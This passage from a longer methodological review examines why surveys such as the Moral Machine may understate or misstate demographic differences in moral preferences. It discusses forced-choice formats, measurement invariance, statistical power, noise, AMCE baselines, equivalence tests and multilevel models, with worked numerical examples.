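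Atari and colleagues used a similar method, called alignment, for the MFQ-2. It starts with all loadings and intercepts free to differ between groups, then sets the groups' averages so that most questions match closely and only a few differ a lot. The result is trustworthy if most questions do work alike across groups.

A tolerance of 0.2 is reasonable when countries differ widely. It is less reassuring for demographic groups, because the Moral Machine's gender gap was only about 0.12 standard deviations. Errors in different questions may cancel out, but if they are mostly in the same direction, they could hide or create a gap of that size.

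### What could invariance mean for pictures?

In the Moral Machine, respondents make separate choices between two drawings instead of answering a scale of related questions. This format avoids some of the problems above. Respondents can't agree with everything or avoid the ends of a scale, and they don't have to compare their own character with their neighbours'. Pictures also need less translation than statements about purity.

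But the drawings can still mean different things to different groups, and researchers rarely test whether they do. The equation still roughly applies if we replace the answer with the chance of choosing an option. The loading is then how strongly a moral preference affects the choice, and the intercept is any lean towards one option for other reasons.

Suppose young and old respondents both want to spare the younger side in 80% of dilemmas, but older respondents misread the small drawings a fifth of the time and then choose at random. The older respondents will spare the younger side in 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 50% = 74% of dilemmas. This six-point gap is as large as the gap between men and women in how often they spare women, even though the young and old respondents have the same values. If the older respondents had favoured the young more strongly, the same misreading could have hidden the difference.

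The signal at the crossing may also mean different things to different groups. In Britain, pedestrians can usually cross against a red signal without breaking the law, while in Germany it is an offence. A British and a German respondent could care equally about obeying the law and still judge the pedestrian differently. Random assignment lets researchers conclude that the red signal changed people's choices, but not that it meant the same thing to everyone.

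Researchers could adapt methods from questionnaires. *Rethinking Measuring Moral Foundations in Prisoners* compares prisoners with other people and tests individual questions. Such tests typically check whether people from two groups who have the same overall score still answer a particular question differently. Two dilemmas per contrast are too few to give each Moral Machine visitor a reliable score. Surveys with many related dilemmas, such as the 30 sacrifice scenarios that Arutyunova and colleagues used, are better suited to these tests.

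The Moral Machine has enough responses for researchers to check whether the gap between male and female respondents over sparing women stays about the same when the figures are elderly people, athletes or doctors. If it does, the gap more likely reflects a general attitude towards sparing women. If it appears for some figures and reverses for others, men and women see the characters differently, and those differences partly cancel out in the small average. A new survey could also ask people afterwards who they thought was in the drawings, whether they thought the pedestrians were breaking the law, and whether they believed the car would kill everyone in its path.

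## How far do the wording and the options on offer decide the result?

The Moral Machine's visitors had to choose which group a car would kill and could not say that it should treat both alike. The psychologists Bigman and Gray (2020) suspected that this forced choice had produced the site's preferences for women, fit people and people of high status. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, they added an option for equal treatment, and nearly everyone chose it over sparing either sex. An extra option that changes the overall result this much may also change how much groups appear to differ.

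### Equal treatment as a third option

Bigman and Gray recruited about 3,000 Americans and Britons through an online panel, roughly matching each country's population by age, gender and ethnicity. After they excluded people who failed attention checks, 1,174 Americans and 1,178 Britons remained. The questions were about general policy and covered each of the Moral Machine's preferences except the one about pets. About half the respondents, chosen at random, had only two options, such as killing men to save women or killing women to save men. The rest could also choose to treat the lives of men and women equally.

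When respondents had only two options, 87.7% chose to save the women, but when they could also choose equal treatment, 97.9% did. Respondents were randomly assigned to one version or the other, which made the two halves comparable, so at least 85% of people would presumably have given both answers. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except whether to save more lives or fewer.

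The 87.7% also depends on the format. Sparing women was one of the weaker preferences in the Moral Machine, where the dilemmas also varied in other ways. Bigman and Gray's question varied only gender, so even a faint preference for women could decide the answer.

In another study by Bigman and Gray, 993 Americans chose which of two cars to allow on the road. One considered only features of the situation, such as how many people would die, while the other also considered age, gender and status. The first car received 89.9% of the votes. Bigman and Gray also argue that if the Moral Machine had made people choose between Black and white pedestrians, the totals might have revealed a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wants racist cars.

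### The Moral Machine team's reply

The Moral Machine's researchers objected to the wording because the first two options mentioned killing and the third did not (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020, *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*). They suggest an equally accurate third option, that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", which sounds much less attractive.

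Bigman and Gray had already tested a less appealing wording of the equal-treatment option in a second study, with 843 Americans. This option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Awad and colleagues note that on half of the questions, the share choosing it was 16 to 27 percentage points lower than the share choosing equal treatment in the first study. The wording may not explain the whole drop, because the second study also used a different panel and included no Britons. On gender, 92.6% still wanted the car to ignore the difference, so the absence of the word "kill" from the first study's option cannot explain most of that study's gender result.

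The reply also argues that Moral Machine visitors could have expressed indifference to age by ignoring it and deciding on other grounds. If millions had done so, the preference for the young would have been weak, but it was one of the strongest. Visitors who ignored age would have spared the younger side half the time, and visitors overall spared it about 75% of the time. Even if everyone else always spared the young, at most about half of visitors could have ignored age. Yet 77% of people in Bigman and Gray's first study wanted cars to treat young and old equally. Unless the two samples differed greatly, some people who favour equal treatment as a policy still save the child when shown a particular child and pensioner.

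Awad and colleagues had their own unpublished data from a page that visitors could open after completing their 13 dilemmas. It had nine sliders, one for each preference, which visitors could set anywhere between, for example, always favouring the young and always favouring the old. The unlabelled midpoint meant equal treatment. On this page, 585,531 people moved at least one slider. The four strong preferences, for humans, larger groups, the young and people crossing legally, remained strong. For gender, fitness, pedestrians against passengers, and staying on course, the most common position was the midpoint, which the researchers regard as consistent with the weak preferences in the original results. The two sets of results clearly conflicted only on social status, where visitors had tended to save people of higher status in the dilemmas but preferred equality on the sliders.

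The sliders started at an estimate of each visitor's own preference, based on the choices they had just made. This probably pulled the answers towards the original results. Awad and colleagues saw the same pattern when they analysed only the sliders that people had moved, but someone who moves a slider may still stop near where it began.

On gender, fitness and status, equality was the most common slider answer, so the slider results support Bigman and Gray about as well as they support the reply. The two teams' results conflict mainly on age.

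### Equality or impartiality?

Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that the third option, "treat equally", is ambiguous. Suppose a car is heading for a woman and can save her only by swerving into a man. A car programmed never to swerve would kill her. That rule is impartial, because her gender plays no part in the decision, but it does not give the two an equal chance of survival. Tossing a coin would be impartial and also equalise their chances. Impartiality rules out certain reasons for a choice, so programmers would still need another rule to determine what the car does.

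Paulo and colleagues asked 102 people about three pairs of possible victims: a man and a woman, a doctor and a homeless person, and a child and an elderly person. Each pair appeared three times, with a different impartial rule as the third option: staying on course, choosing at random, or alternating between the two kinds of victim. Participants chose staying on course 76% of the time when it was offered, random choice 67% and alternation 61%. Some may have chosen to stay on course because they dislike intervening rather than because they wanted to be impartial.

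The table shows how support for treating the two sides alike changed with the wording.

| Third option | Chosen for gender | Chosen for age |
|---|---|---|
| Treat both equally (Bigman and Gray, first study) | 97.9% | 77.3% |
| Decide without considering personal features (Bigman and Gray, second study) | 92.6% | 61.1% |
| Stay on course, choose at random or alternate (Paulo and colleagues) | 89.5% | 41.2% |

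On gender, a large majority chose the third option whatever the wording. On age, support for it fell from over three quarters to 41% in the last survey, where the other 59% wanted to save the child. That survey had 102 people, so its figure for age could easily be off by several points, but chance is unlikely to explain a fall of 20 points from the row above. The surveys also recruited different people, so wording may not be the only cause.

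### Does the format change differences between groups?

Bigman and Gray's article and the reply both concentrate on overall preferences, and neither examines whether the extra option widens or narrows the gap between groups such as men and women. Both teams have made data public, but nobody appears to have published a reanalysis by group. The slider data look especially suitable for one. Each slider user answered in both formats, and the slider users are probably largely the same people as the roughly 586,000 who gave the Moral Machine demographic information, since the two numbers almost match.

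A forced choice can hide a group difference. In this invented example, people who want equal treatment split evenly when they have to choose a side.

| | Would save women | Would save men | Want equal treatment | Save women in a forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 20% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| Men | 40% | 20% | 40% | 60% |

The forced choice shows no gap, but women are twice as likely as men to want equal treatment.

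A forced choice can also create a gap between groups. Suppose 90% of each sex want equal treatment and the other 10% split evenly between saving men and saving women. When the supporters of equal treatment have to choose, 55% of them favour their own sex. Women then save the women in 54.5% of dilemmas, while men save the women in 45.5%. This nine-point gap is larger than the six-point gap in the Moral Machine, although the two sexes have the same views on how to program the car.

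The published evidence does not show how often either happens. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) describes a survey in which ten people judged each of many everyday situations, choosing the better of two actions or answering "neutral". People in every demographic group the researchers recorded favoured actions that showed a particular trait at similar rates. Group differences can therefore be weak even when people can decline to choose. But the survey had no forced-choice version for comparison, and the researchers recommend larger and more culturally varied samples.

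Comparing group gaps from separate studies is a poor way to tell whether the format changes them. *How does the method change what we measure?*, which tests traffic dilemmas in virtual reality and in text, notes that effect sizes are hard to compare between studies because set-ups and statistical models differ. A better test would randomly assign people from one population to the two formats, as Bigman and Gray did, and then compare the group differences.

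Even that test would have to allow for ceiling effects. When nearly everyone gives the same answer, groups cannot differ much. If 97.9% of a sample that is half women choose equal treatment, the gap between the sexes cannot exceed 4.2 points. In the forced version, where 87.7% saved the women, the gap could have reached almost 25 points.

Suppose commitment to equal treatment follows a bell curve in each of two groups, and the second group's average is half a standard deviation higher. People choose equal treatment if their commitment exceeds a threshold. If the threshold lies midway between the two averages, 40% of the first group and 60% of the second will choose it. If a more attractive wording lowers the threshold until 97% of the first group choose it, 99% of the second group will too. The gap falls from 20 points to two, and the standardised difference from 0.40 to about 0.16, even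 though nobody's commitment has changed.

A result near the ceiling is still evidence that the groups agree on the question as asked, but it doesn't show whether they would agree on a harder one, such as whether a car should ignore gender even if that made people less willing to buy it. Differences in commitment are easier to detect when a question splits respondents more evenly.

### Scenarios without the usual cues

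The Moral Machine's drawings, like the Moral Sense Test's artificial dilemmas, leave out many of the cues that groups might respond to differently. They don't indicate the characters' religion, race, nationality or politics, so visitors who would favour members of their own faith could not do so.

A survey of preferences between chatbot answers suggests how much such cues matter, though it compares countries, not groups within them. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), researchers, most of them at Meta, studied whether people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India preferred answers that express different values. The polling company YouGov recruited a representative sample of 3,000 adults in each country.

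They used two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular and rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression. Both explain much of the variation between countries in that survey, which asks about God, abortion, homosexuality and national pride.

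Zhang and colleagues asked about ordinary requests, such as how to overcome stage fright or who the Normans were. People's preferences had very similar distributions in all five countries, and the two dimensions did not explain differences between the countries. The researchers suggest this may be because the requests were not political. French and Indian people can disagree about the importance of God and still want the same advice on public speaking. Similar preferences on everyday requests therefore do not show that people from different countries would want the same answer about abortion.

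### Choosing among similar answers

People with different values can reveal the difference only if the options they choose from differ too. AI developers often train chatbots on preference datasets, in which people pick the best of several answers to a request, usually all written by language models. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who tells a chatbot about a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, others a secular one. If all the replies on offer are secular, the dataset will not show who would have preferred a religious one.

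Their survey avoided this problem by offering answers selected to express different values. Each participant saw 20 of 60 requests. Each request came with three of these answers, one from each end of one of two value dimensions and one in between, plus a model's default answer. In all five countries, people's choices varied widely, and the average was near the middle of both dimensions.

The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 leading language models and used another model, GPT-4o, to classify the answers. In English, nearly all the models' scores fell on the secular, self-expressive side, and their range covered only 41% of people's scores. On average, four answers sampled independently from the same model included at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time and at least one survival-oriented answer 30% of the time. Raising the models' temperature, a setting that makes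 their word choices more random, did not reliably broaden the values they expressed.

The contrast between people and models is probably real, but some of the spread among people must be chance. Each person's score on a dimension is an average over roughly seven requests. If people picked at random among the three selected answers, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some people may look traditional or secular by luck, or because they preferred an answer for its style.

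A survey can greatly understate group differences when the options it offers are similar. Suppose 80% of one group and 20% of another would choose a religious answer whenever one was available, but only 15% of answer sets include one. The first group would choose religious answers in 12% of all comparisons and the second in 3%, so a 60-point difference in preference would appear as a 9-point difference in the data. If 60% of the sets included a religious answer, the gap would be 36 points.

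Zhang and colleagues' remedy is negatively correlated sampling, which makes an answer less likely to enter a set if the set already contains a similar one. They did this by asking one model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values". The share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one survival-oriented answer rose from 30% to 53%.

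To test whether this helps models learn different preferences, they took requests from conversations in the PRISM dataset and compared three sets of answers:

- answers sampled independently from one model;
- PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models;
- answers that one model wrote together under the new instruction.

GPT-4o picked whichever answer better expressed a chosen value, such as tradition. The researchers used these choices to adapt two Llama models by four common methods, then had GPT-4o judge whether the adapted models expressed the value more than the originals did. The models that received further training won about half the comparisons when the answers were sampled independently, no better than chance, and around 70 to 90% with the new answers. One model with the new instruction worked much better than 21 models without it.

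The experiment shows that varied options make a known preference easier to learn. GPT-4o both made the choices and judged the outcome, so the experiment did not test whether people would like the resulting chatbots.

The researchers then used the method to build a dataset, Community Alignment, which has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 requests, so researchers can measure how much people disagree about the same answers. People also explained their choice in 44% of the comparisons, which may help to separate preferences about values from preferences about length or tone. A subset of 2,215 people is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity.

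### People with conflicting values of their own

Offering more varied options doesn't help people express values that concern a whole set of decisions. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) examines people who hold several priorities at once, such as saving the most lives, protecting their family and treating everyone equally. It shows mathematically that some of these priorities can go unrecorded when people compare two options in one case at a time.

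Suppose a rule must give each of two equally valuable gifts to Ann or Ben, and a respondent wants them to get one each. When researchers ask who should get the first gift, she prefers whoever won't get the second. If she doesn't know who that is, her wish for equality favours neither answer. Now suppose she also very slightly prefers Ann, her sister. That will be her only reason to choose, so she will lean towards Ann for both gifts. A standard learning method will conclude that Ann should get both, which the respondent would consider worse than any outcome except Ben getting both.

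Flanigan and Si prove that when a priority cancels out in this way, no number of single-case comparisons can reveal how much it matters to someone. A strong egalitarian may answer less consistently than someone who cares mostly about family, but carelessness could equally explain the inconsistency.

Equal treatment of men and women can work the same way. It requires a car to make the same decision when a man and a woman trade places, and a single drawing can't test that. This helps explain how 88% of people can save women in a forced choice while 98% want equal treatment as a policy. It also means two groups could place very different weight on equality and still lean the same way in every dilemma. Researchers would see the same preference at different strengths and might miss that the groups disagree about equal treatment.

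People can still struggle to decide when their priorities do apply to a single case. Flanigan and Si analysed 20 interviews from an earlier study in which people decided who should receive a kidney. In 18, the person showed some sign of indecision, such as going back and forth or saying the choice was difficult.

Researchers simulated people who weigh five features of possible recipients, to estimate what happens when undecided people must choose anyway. When undecided, some tossed a coin, some followed their most important priority, and some chose the recipient most like themselves. In each case, the learning method misjudged how much the features mattered to them, by 14 to 24% of the largest possible error. The resulting rules lost only 0.5 to 2.6% of the available benefit on average, but 17 to 39% in the worst single decision. Choosing the most similar recipient did the most damage on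 both measures. If real people behave like this, forced choices will add differences between groups that come from how people break ties.

In the simulations, letting people report that they were undecided avoided these distortions and usually made learning faster. With a moderate amount of indecision, the error after 100 questions was 0.014 out of a maximum of 2, compared with 0.16 for an ideal forced choice and 0.34 when the researchers discarded undecided answers. Asking whether people were torn or did not care made almost no further difference.

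These gains depend on people reporting indecision accurately. Flanigan and Si warn that real respondents may report it too often to avoid the effort of deciding. If one group did so more than another, the option would create a group difference unrelated to their values.

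## Can a survey of millions still miss real differences?

A shortage of respondents can't explain why the Moral Machine's broad gender and age differences look weak. The standard error of the gap between men and women is only about 0.11 percentage points, or 0.16 if everyone gave the same answer to both of their gender dilemmas. A gap of one point would be at least six standard errors from zero. Awad and colleagues would almost certainly have detected it, even at the strictest threshold they used, a p-value below 0.0001. (This precision does nothing to correct for who took part, or for questions that mean different things to different groups.)

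A survey of millions may still include too few people from a small country, or from a subgroup such as elderly religious women, to measure their preferences precisely. Random noise in people's answers and averaging over different scenarios can also shrink or hide a difference, even in a sample that large.

### Where statistical power runs out

Statistical power is the chance that a study detects a real difference of a given size, and researchers usually aim for 80%. At the usual 5% threshold, an estimate has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as significant. For 80% of estimates to be significant, the true gap has to be 0.84 standard errors larger than that, or about 2.8 standard errors in total.

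Awad and colleagues did no power calculation, and the countries they compared had between 101 and 448,125 respondents. Suppose a country has 100 respondents, 70 of them men, and each judges two gender dilemmas, so men make 140 choices and women make 60. If the choices are independent and split about evenly, the standard error of the gender gap is √(0.25/140 + 0.25/60), or 7.7 percentage points. The gap would have to be about 22 points to be detected 80% of the time.

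If the true gap were six points, as in the whole sample, this survey would detect it only 12% of the time. A significant estimate would also be misleading, because it would have to exceed 15 points, more than two and a half times the true gap. Detecting a six-point gap with 80% power takes roughly 1,100 choices per group. With 70% men and two dilemmas per person, that means about 1,300 people.

Even the country's overall average is uncertain. If its respondents spare the younger side in 75% of 200 choices, the 95% margin of error is six percentage points either way. That gives an average marginal component effect (AMCE) of 0.5, plus or minus 0.12. Most countries' AMCEs for age lie between about 0.4 and 0.6, so the margin of error for a sample this small covers that whole range.

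These calculations are optimistic because they treat each person's answers as independent. If any two answers by the same person correlate at 0.3, the smallest detectable gender gap in the small country rises from 22 points to 25. At that correlation, even if everyone judged unlimited dilemmas, 30 women would provide only as much information as 100 independent choices, and the survey would have 80% power only for gaps of about 17 points or more.

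Studying several traits at once requires much larger samples. Suppose researchers want to know whether the gender gap is wider among religious people than among others, and the four groups are equally large. Each gender gap comes from half the sample, and the comparison combines the errors of both gaps, which doubles the standard error. Detecting a six-point gender gap takes about 2,200 choices, while detecting a six-point difference between the two gaps takes four times as many, about 8,700. A three-point difference takes about 35,000.

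The Moral Machine has enough data to compare groups defined by combinations of the six traits worldwide, but not within most countries. Splitting people in two on each trait creates 64 groups per country, or 8,320 across 130 countries. These groups would average 59 people each, but most would be far smaller because a few large countries supplied much of the sample.

Researchers who run many tests also need stricter thresholds. Awad and colleagues estimated the effects of six traits on nine preferences, and chance alone would make about three of those 54 coefficients significant at the 5% level. They used a threshold of 1% or lower. Testing the gender gap separately in 130 countries would produce six or seven significant gaps by chance at the 5% level. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, but it raises the detectable gap in the small country from 22 points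 to 34. A study could therefore find a significant gender gap in only a few countries even if every country had a gap of six points.

Most surveys about algorithms are also too small to reliably detect small group differences. Lima and colleagues' hiring experiment had about 150 people per description. Assuming half were men, it had 80% power to detect a gender difference only if the standardised difference (d) was at least about 0.46, nearly four times the Moral Machine's gender gap.

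### How noise shrinks a difference

Surveying more people makes an estimate more precise but leaves each answer just as noisy. The reliability of a measure is the share of its variance that reflects real differences between people; the rest is random error. If reliability is 0.5, the error doubles the variance and makes the standard deviation √2 times as large. Since d is the gap between group averages divided by the standard deviation, the observed d is 1/√2, or about 0.71, of the true one. A true d of 0.20 appears as 0.14, and the share of variance explained by group falls from 1% to 0.5%. Psychologists call this shrinkage attenuation. Surveying a million more people would make the estimate of 0.14 more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 0.20.

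Measurement error in the trait that defines the groups shrinks the observed differences further. If religiosity is measured with a reliability of 0.7 and the moral answer with a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation is √(0.7 × 0.5), or about 0.59, times the true one. Age and sex are easier to measure, so this error probably affects comparisons by religion and politics more.

Averaging several of a person's answers reduces noise, which may explain why the gender gap was about d = 0.12 in the Moral Machine's single clicks but 0.32 in Arutyunova and colleagues' averages of 30 ratings. Suppose people's answers to any two dilemmas correlate at 0.2. One answer then measures a person's general attitude with a reliability of 0.2, while an average of 30 has a reliability of 0.88. A true gap of 0.30 would appear as 0.13 in single answers and 0.28 in the averages. This example shows that equal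 differences between men and women could produce such unequal results, but it doesn't prove that the differences were equal, because the correlation of 0.2 is invented and the two studies asked different questions.

### How often do people change their answers?

Researchers can estimate reliability by asking people the same question twice. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) had 288 people, mostly British, rate six dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five, on a scale from 1 (definitely should do it) to 7 (definitely should not). They rated the dilemmas again six to eight days later, with the characters' names changed to make the dilemmas harder to recognise.

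The two ratings of a dilemma correlated at 0.66 on average. About half of the ratings changed, and 14% crossed the midpoint, meaning the person now favoured the opposite action. These reversals averaged 3.6 points, more than half the length of the scale. The reversal rate ranged from 8% when a surgeon could kill a patient for organs to 20% when someone could divert poisonous gas from five workers to one. Most people reversed at least one of their six judgments.

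If the changes were all random error, a reliability of 0.66 would shrink a standardised difference to about 0.81 of its true size. But people might have genuinely changed their minds. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested this by inviting everyone back a week later, and 241 people provided usable answers. Changes caused by good reasons should last, but people who had reversed a judgment were more likely than others to reverse one again. Only 16% said that thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them had changed their mind, and these people accounted for about a fifth of the reversals. The researchers acknowledge that people often misjudge why they changed an answer, so these explanations are not conclusive.

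Judgments about trolley-style dilemmas do not seem unusually unstable. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) compared them with judgments about statements from two moral questionnaires and found similar stability on three measures.

How consistently people answer depends heavily on how hard the choice is. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, repeating some pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They analysed 52 people in the larger of their two studies. When one patient had a clear advantage, people departed from their usual choice 1% of the time or less. In three controversial cases, they did so 12 to 14% of the time. They also took longer over these unusual answers, which suggests they found the decision difficult rather than answering carelessly.

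In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with 404 people who completed three to five sessions. Depending on the case, people departed from their usual choice about 6 to 20% of the time on average, and more often when the case involved more trade-offs. Some participants changed their choices because they simplified their rule over time, considering fewer facts about the patients. Others seemed to vary at random. The 404 were a minority of the 1,227 people who had passed the attention checks, so they may have been more conscientious than the rest, and the general public may be less consistent.

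### Errors in a choice between two options

Random error on a long rating scale can cancel out in a group's average. In a choice between two options it can't, because an error replaces one answer with its opposite. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, work out the consequences for surveys like the Moral Machine. They assume that each person has a true preference but gives the opposite answer with probability τ. Two answers to the same question match if both are right or both are wrong:

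chance of a match = (1 − τ)² + τ² = 1 − 2τ(1 − τ)

The observed AMCE is then the true one multiplied by (1 − 2τ).

To estimate τ, Clayton and colleagues repeated eight published political experiments with 3,289 Americans. Each person made five choices, then repeated the first with the positions of the two options swapped. The two answers matched only 77% of the time on average, with a range of 73% to 81% across experiments. None of the 9,472 respondents in the team's surveys reported noticing a repeated question. A match rate of 77% implies that 13% of answers were wrong and that the observed AMCEs were about a quarter too small.

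In a typical experiment, the new averages (AMCEs) still correlated at 0.9 with the published ones, so reproducible averages don't prove that individual answers are reliable. This also applies to the Moral Machine, where Awad and colleagues found very similar AMCEs whether a dilemma came first or thirteenth in a session.

If men and women make errors equally often, the measured gap between them shrinks. If people who see the same dilemma twice give the same answer 77% of the time, a true gap of eight points would appear as about six. This rate is unknown for the Moral Machine because visitors were extremely unlikely to see the same dilemma twice.

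Groups that make errors at different rates are harder to compare. Suppose 80% of women and 85% of men truly prefer an option, but women mistakenly choose the option they don't prefer 5% of the time and men 20% of the time. The survey will record 77% support among women and 71% among men, which reverses the true difference. Clayton and colleagues found that reliability varied somewhat with respondents' characteristics, and they advise researchers to estimate it separately for each group they compare.

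Their correction works only if errors are unrelated to preferences. In realistic political experiments, they found no sign that the options' features affected how often people contradicted themselves. The kidney studies, however, found that this rate differed greatly between easy and hard cases. Some people may also have no settled preference in a close case, and then neither of their answers is an error. The correction is therefore best used to show how large a gap could be, unless researchers have checked reliability for the kind of dilemma in question.

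In the Moral Machine, some of the noise may have come from the pictures. Visitors could click a button to read a description of the characters and their fates. The AMCEs were larger among people who did, so Awad and colleagues infer that the published effects may be underestimates. But visitors chose whether to read the description, and those who did may have been more careful or had stronger views. The published comparison also doesn't show whether gaps between demographic groups were larger among readers.

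### Differences that cancel out

A precisely measured average difference can be close to zero because large differences in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose women spare female pedestrians 15 points more often than men do, but spare female passengers 15 points less often. If the two kinds of dilemma are equally common, the overall gender gap is zero. If two thirds of the dilemmas involve pedestrians, the gap is 5 points.

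Awad and colleagues examined how overall preferences changed between passengers and pedestrians, and between legal and illegal crossings. Their demographic regressions adjusted for these features but estimated only one average gap between groups for each preference. They have enough data to estimate the gap separately for each situation. Splitting a million choices into three equal parts would raise the standard error of a gender gap to only about 0.2 percentage points.

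The two analyses of age could also have missed a curved pattern. The regression fitted a straight line, and the other analysis compared the youngest and oldest quarters of respondents. If both quarters spared children less often than middle-aged people did, the line could be flat and the comparison could show no difference.

The answer depends on the mix of scenarios, so researchers need to decide which mix they care about. Clayton and colleagues note that researchers can weight the average to reflect a different mix, citing work by de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai. A carmaker, for example, could give more weight to the accidents that happen most often.

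### Comparing AMCEs between groups

When a feature has more than two versions, an AMCE compares each version with a baseline the researcher picks. *Measuring Subgroup Preferences in Conjoint Experiments* (Leeper, Hobolt and Tilley, 2019) shows that this choice can give differences between groups an "arbitrary sign, size, and significance". In the invented survey below, the characters in each dilemma may be elderly people, adults or children. The first two columns of figures show how often men and women spare each age group.

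| Character | Women | Men | Women minus men | Difference in AMCEs, elderly as baseline | Difference in AMCEs, adult as baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elderly person | 40% | 35% | +5 | baseline | +15 |
| Adult | 50% | 60% | −10 | −15 | baseline |
| Child | 60% | 55% | +5 | 0 | +15 |

Women spare children five percentage points more often than men do, but the gap in the average marginal component effect (AMCE) depends on the baseline. With the elderly person as the baseline, the AMCE of being a child is 20 points for both sexes, so men and women seem to agree about children. With the adult as the baseline, it is +10 for women and −5 for men, so they seem to disagree by 15 points.

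Leeper and colleagues recommend comparing how often each group chooses each version, as in the first two columns of figures. They also recommend an omnibus F-test, which checks for any difference between the groups across all versions of a feature together. Its result doesn't depend on which version is the baseline.

The choice of baseline barely affects the Moral Machine's nine main preferences. Each compares two sides, such as women and men, so swapping the baseline changes only the sign. It matters more for the site's ranking of individual characters, in which Awad and colleagues compared each one with an adult man or woman. If male and female respondents valued that adult differently, they would appear to differ over every other character too.

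In research on elections, the political scientists Abramson, Koçak and Magazinnik have warned against reading an AMCE as the majority's preference. The same mistake can hide a disagreement between groups. In the earlier example, the AMCE was 0.26 in favour of youth although 60% of respondents slightly favoured the old. A group in which everyone spares the younger side in 63% of dilemmas would have the same AMCE. Comparing the two AMCEs would show no difference, even though most people in the first group lean towards the old and everyone in the second leans towards the young.

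### Testing whether a difference is small enough

An equivalence test checks whether a difference between groups is smaller than a preset limit in either direction. It usually consists of two tests, one for whether the difference is significantly below the positive limit and one for whether it is significantly above the negative limit. If each uses a 5% threshold, both are significant when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between the limits.

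Suppose women and men each make 10,000 independent choices, and women choose an option 1.5 points more often. The standard error is 0.71 points, and the 90% interval runs from 0.3 to 2.7. The gap passes the equivalence test if the limit is three points but fails if it is two. The gap is also significantly different from zero (p = 0.03), so with the three-point limit, the researchers can conclude that a gap exists and is smaller than three points.

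The next table applies three limits to two real surveys and one imaginary one. The Moral Machine interval allows for rounding in the published coefficient and assumes a standard error twice the minimum.

| Gender gap | 90% interval (points) | Below 2 points? | Below 4 points? | Below 10 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Machine, sparing women | about 5 to 7 | no | no | yes |
| Swedish survey by Habla and colleagues, saving more lives | about −2 to 3 | not shown | yes | yes |
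| Country of 100 people, observed gap of zero | −13 to 13 | not shown | not shown | not shown |

The Moral Machine data leave little doubt about the size of the gap, so whether it counts as negligible depends almost entirely on where the limit is set. Someone who had already seen a six-point gap, which amounts to 60,000 choices in every million, could set the limit at ten points to call it negligible or at four to call it important.

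The limit also needs a clear unit. The Moral Machine's religious difference is nine points per standard deviation, which is within a ten-point limit, but 18 points between fairly religious and fairly irreligious people, which exceeds it.

The small country's men and women gave identical answers on average, but it fails even the ten-point test because showing that two groups are similar takes a lot of data. If the true gap is zero, researchers need about 10,700 independent choices per group for an 80% chance of showing that the gap is below two points. Halving the limit to one point quadruples the number to about 43,000.

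### Borrowing strength across small groups

Researchers who want results for many small groups have an alternative to estimating each one separately. A multilevel model treats the groups as related and pulls each group's estimate towards the average of all groups, most strongly where the data are weakest. In the simplest version, the share of weight given to a group's own data is:

weight = V / (V + SE²)

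Here V is the variance of the true gaps across groups, and SE is the standard error of the group's own estimate.

Suppose the gender gap averages six points across countries and the true gaps have a standard deviation of three points, so V is 9. The country with 100 respondents has a standard error of 7.7, which gives its own data a weight of 0.13. If its observed gap is 20 points, the model's estimate is 6 + 0.13 × 14, or about eight. A country with 10,000 respondents and the same proportion of men has a standard error of 0.77 and a weight of 0.94. If its observed gap is also 20 points, the model's estimate is about 19.

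So under the model, 20 points is probably a fluke in the small country and probably real in the large one. If the model's assumptions are right, the typical error for the small country falls from 7.7 points to 2.8. The same method works for combinations of traits. An estimate for elderly religious women in one country can draw on data from other elderly people, other religious women and similar countries.

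The gain in precision makes estimates less accurate for groups that really are unusual. If men in the small country were five points more inclined than women to spare women, the model's estimate would on average still show women more inclined by about 4.5 points. A map of such estimates would make small countries look alike even if they were not. Researchers can reduce the problem by including facts that might explain the differences, such as a country's wealth or main religion, and by reporting an interval for each group. They should also report the estimated variation between groups. When the groups are all small, that estimate is uncertain too, and the results may look similar mostly because the model pulled them strongly together.

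## Are groups alike while individuals disagree?

Groups may also give similar answers because they hold similar values. Banerjee, Huebner and Hauser found tiny group differences in their analysis of 145 Moral Sense Test scenarios, and related them to the idea that all humans share a moral sense that limits how far cultures can diverge. One reason to take this idea seriously is that approval on the test's website fell by 78 percentage points from the trolley switch case to the footbridge case, while demographic groups barely differed. A shared moral sense could explain this, but so could a shared culture, since most visitors came from English-speaking countries.

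The psychologist Janet Hyde's narrower gender similarities hypothesis is that men and women are alike on most, but not all, psychological traits. It doesn't depend on an inborn moral sense.

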